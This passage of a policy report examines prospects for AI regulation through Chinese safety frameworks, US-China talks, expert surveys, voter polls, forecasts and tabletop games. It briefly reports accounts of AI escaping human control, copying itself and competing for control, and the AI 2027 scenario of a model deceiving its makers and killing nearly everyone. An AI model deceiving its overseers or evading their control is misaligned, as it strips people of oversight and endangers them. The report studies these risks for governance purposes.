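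China's statements sound much closer to those of the safety researchers. In September 2024 its cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A third edition followed in September 2026. The day after its release, the foreign ministry said it wanted the UN to play the main role in global AI governance, ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

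In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that an intelligence explosion might produce goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It also criticized unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs that bypass the UN.

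American officials have some reason for suspicion, because a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. But China put the same fears into guidance for its own developers, which diplomacy alone would not require. The statements do not invite foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026. It has 38 member countries and aims to promote cooperation and help developing countries use AI, according to Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*. The organization is not an inspectorate, and in the classification by Ho and colleagues it is nearest to the collaborative for access.

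In 1946 the United States led in nuclear technology and proposed international control of it, but the Soviet Union refused. By 2026 the United States led in AI and was refusing China's calls for global governance. Trump gave his reasons after meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and said "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

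### The talks between the United States and China

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two presidents did agree at that meeting to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Before travelling to Shenzhen for the next summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a dialogue there would also include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

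A hotline is useful only if the government using it knows that something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Even a modest agreement with China would therefore require a domestic rule that Congress has not passed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thought China was near enough to the lead to believe it could catch up.

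Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said on November 20. He also said that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit included the military understanding. Without a written text, the two armed forces have no shared definition of a major operation or of how much a person must do to count as involved.

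## What surveys, forecasts and exercises say

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the United Nations had created a regulator for advanced AI. To judge whether one will be created, researchers have surveyed experts and voters, made forecasts and role-played future scenarios. Most of the surveys asked what governments should do, and very few asked what they will do or when.

### Expert opinion

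The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to know how well policymakers would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so it had a researcher, Jonah Sinick, study how they had handled earlier dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a past danger a good comparison. Such a danger becomes serious at an unpredictable time, when the world has little experience of it. Dealing with it requires global cooperation and careful work in advance. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

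Most of the cases were poor comparisons. Climate change mainly hurts poor people in poor countries, so officials have less personal reason to act. Solar storms do too little damage, and smallpox had existed for millennia before anyone tried to eradicate it. The 2008 financial crisis hurt many powerful people who had failed to prevent it, which Sinick found mildly discouraging. Senior officials had ignored warnings about unlikely but very large losses, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. But Sinick relied on a single book about the crisis, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions. He also looked briefly at the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which may be a more hopeful case. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

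Emerj, a market research company, asked 32 AI researchers with doctorates what business and government leaders should do to make sure AI leads to a better future. One of them called a 2017 Royal Society report recent, so the interviews probably took place around then. In *The Role of Business and Government Leaders in Guiding Post-Human Intelligence*, Emerj reports that 81 per cent wanted leaders to do something, but 63 per cent (about 20 people) thought they should avoid regulation and only 34 per cent (about 11) thought it was needed. The question did not mention regulation, so Emerj inferred these views from open answers, and only a few of the answers it published clearly reject regulation.

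Experts have been much more favourable towards specific safety measures. In 2023 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies building AGI should assess the risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. Experts from the companies agreed with the proposed measures slightly more than the others did. However, the survey was about what companies should do, and someone who wants every company to hire an auditor may not want the government to require it.

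### The Millennium Project's study

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, ran the largest of these expert studies online from November 15 to December 31, 2023. It defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and solve new problems by itself about as well as people or better. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. Participants could read each other's comments and change their answers until the deadline, so their answers were not independent.

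The study proposed a UN agency that would certify that each country's licensing procedure met a common standard. A developer would first have to prove to its own government that its system was safe, and outside inspectors would make unannounced visits afterwards. Participants rated possible features of the agency from 0 to 10. Seventy per cent gave a 9 or 10 to the ability to turn off a system that broke the rules, but only 39 per cent rated national licensing that highly. The proposal covers only nonmilitary systems, which leaves out the ones governments would be least willing to open to inspectors.

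Participants also rated how effective five models of global governance would be. Between 179 and 190 people rated each one.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, helped by narrow AI systems | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to other international bodies | 47% | 29% | 25% |
| AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 45% | 30% | 25% |
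| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

Only one model got a majority, and it was a narrow one. A UN agency and a system that nobody owns scored within two points of each other, though they are nearly opposite ideas. Even in a random sample of this size, each figure could be off by about seven points, so the ranking means little. The participants also judged how well each model would work if it existed, so a person could give the UN agency the top rating while thinking that governments would never create it.

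Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, has since called for a more modest first step. In January 2026 he asked the UN to study whether an AGI agency was feasible, preferably through a faster process than usual (Glenn 2026). He still thought both the agency and national licensing had to be in place before anyone released AGI on the internet.

### Polls on an American AI agency

American voters seem to support creating an AI agency. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 80 per cent of 2,509 adults favoured one in February 2026, including 85 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. The programme, based at the University of Maryland, said the agency would monitor new AI, define best practices, recommend policies and enforce regulation. This could describe an agency that mostly gives advice, like Calo's commission, or one that can keep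 a product off the market, like Tutt's. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters in a later Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

In a Vanderbilt University poll published in March, 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77 per cent of 1,002 registered voters considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But only 51 per cent thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, while 54 per cent thought the technology industry should.

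Among surveys on approval before release, the one in the Maryland Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did the most to show people both sides. In the summer of 2025, the programme had 1,202 adults read five arguments for and five against requiring new AI programs to pass a test run by the government or an approved outsider. Between 59 and 69 per cent found each opposing argument convincing, and the most convincing was that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. Even so, 79 per cent ended up in favour.

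Some of that support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70 per cent rated the proposal above the midpoint, and another 15 per cent called it just tolerable. The proposal concerned programs that make decisions about things like loans, jobs and medical insurance, so a person could want those tested without having an opinion about how to control superintelligence.

### How wording moves the answer

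The AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for government oversight of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about such oversight in eight ways on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), puts support between 59 and 78 per cent. Support was highest when voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. It was lowest for existing government tests for national security risks, where the question included a warning that such tests might slow American companies down. Mandatory safety testing before release, which is more coercive than the existing tests, got 71 per cent.

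In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), voters preferred required government review before release to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. The question gave no arguments for or against either approach. The poll ended the day before the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so voters had not yet seen what a compulsory government decision could look like.

Support for stopping development varies even more depending on the alternatives offered. The table combines two of the institute's questions with one from a Quinnipiac University poll, reported in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

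| Choices offered | Share choosing a ban or pause |
|---|---|
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| A pause, slower development, the present pace, or faster development | 30% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Campaigners on either side could truthfully cite these figures, the first as evidence that most Americans want a ban and the last as evidence that few do. Most people appear to want something between a ban and no rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent chose slower development and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet mandatory independent safety standards.

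Support for international cooperation was also lower when the question offered independent action as the alternative. In the Maryland programme's February survey, 77 per cent wanted the United States to work with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Three months later, Fox News asked voters whether the country should coordinate with others on AI regulation or act independently, and they split 51 to 49. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, though 78 per cent of Republicans had favoured the treaty in the earlier survey.

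### Human enhancement

Far more pollsters have asked about AI than about human enhancement. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips implanted in the brain to help people process information faster and more accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports that 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society and 13 per cent thought it would be good. It also reports that 83 per cent wanted the implants tested to a higher standard than the one for existing medical devices.

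Officials could meet that demand by giving the Food and Drug Administration stricter rules, so the demand is not evidence of support for a new enhancement agency. Among Emerj's researchers, those who expected the singularity to come from people merging with machines were the most likely to call for regulation. One of them, Eyal Amir, wanted governments to strictly limit cognitive prostheses immediately. An unnamed respondent suggested agencies like those that oversee genetic engineering and IVF, a proposal similar to Fukuyama's plan.

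### Whether opinion becomes law

Popular proposals often fail in Congress. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a compromise bill to expand the checks fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Under Wilson's theory, the bill failed because most supporters had other priorities, while a determined minority would vote against any senator who backed it. A poll that counts everyone equally does not measure how strongly each side cares.

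The midterm elections gave some evidence that voters now care enough about AI to affect Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But because the question combined the two, the 56 per cent could include people who were angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills and had no view on an AI regulator. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and legislators could respond to those without addressing dangerous models.

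In an Associated Press-NORC poll from October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Congress could satisfy many of them with a law on retraining. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote addresses control more directly. It would make companies keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch, but the question did not specify who would control it.

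Polls are poor evidence of when governments will act. Support for the Maryland programme's proposal to test AI before use was 79 per cent in the summer of 2025 and 78 per cent the following February. Government policy changed sharply a few months later, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Steady public support may have made it easier for officials to act, but it cannot explain why they acted in June.

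### Forecasts

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people estimate the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, which is closer to what someone wondering about a future regulator wants to know. Every question needs resolution terms, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. For AI regulation, the answer can depend on these terms. The table applies broad and narrow terms to the state of AI regulation in early December 2026.

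| Question | Broad terms | Narrow terms |
|---|---|---|
| Does the United States have an AI agency? | Yes, a centre that tests models | No, nothing independent with binding powers |
| Has it required a licence for an AI model? | Yes, an export licence for two models in June | No, no law requires permission before every release |
| Has it reached an agreement on AI with China? | Yes, the presidents agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents | No, there is no treaty |

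The date matters as much as the definition. If Congress had a 15 per cent chance each year of creating an independent safety regulator, the chance that one would exist would be 56 per cent after five years and 80 per cent after ten. The 15 per cent is only an example, and the real chance would probably jump after a serious accident or a change of president.

Whether the regulator would arrive in time also depends on when the singularity comes. Boris Grozdanoff, a participant in the Millennium Project's study, gave a 90 per cent chance of a singularity within six years, or by about the end of 2029. If the United States had a 15 per cent chance each year of creating the regulator, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so in the three years before then. At the same yearly rate, someone who expected the singularity in 2045 could be fairly confident that the regulator would come first.

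### Games and scenarios

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies and respond to events the organisers describe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Races between teams were destabilising, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

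These results depend on rules the designers chose, including how fast AI improves and what happens when a team neglects safety. If players reached an agreement in 30 of the 43 games, that would not mean real governments had a 70 per cent chance of reaching one. The players also avoid most of what delays a real regulator. A team acting as the American government can create an agency once its few members agree, without winning 60 votes in the Senate or facing a lawsuit.

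The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In their story, the Chinese government centralises its country's AI research, and its spies steal a model from the leading American company. In late 2027 a leaked memo reveals that the company's newest model may be deceiving its makers. The White House responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the company from inside. The story then splits into two endings, neither of which depends on Congress creating an agency. In one, the committee narrowly votes to continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows the work down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to the leading company.

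A detailed story like this can seem more likely than it is. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Even professionals misjudge this. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

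Scenarios are still useful for finding weaknesses in a plan. In *AI 2027*, the company uses the dangerous model internally before releasing it, and export controls are weakest at that stage. Legislators can learn from the story to cover internal use, even if they think its events are very unlikely.

### Earlier expectations and the events of 2026

The American government intervened earlier than several writers had expected. The 2013 notes on regulatory lags suggested that a takeoff might last five years or more without meaningful political control, and *AI 2027* placed the White House's oversight committee in late 2027. Officials imposed the export controls of June 2026 in response to a model's hacking ability, rather than to a stolen model or signs of deception.

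Sinick's worry about risks that are nobody's job has proved better founded. No single office is in charge of the American review of new models. But unlike before the financial crisis, when they ignored the danger, officials acted once they saw what Mythos could do, before any disaster had happened.

International bodies have developed much more slowly than the Millennium Project hoped. The UN has a scientific panel but no agency that could certify national licences. The American government chose an officially voluntary review of new models, which is a weaker system than most voters wanted.
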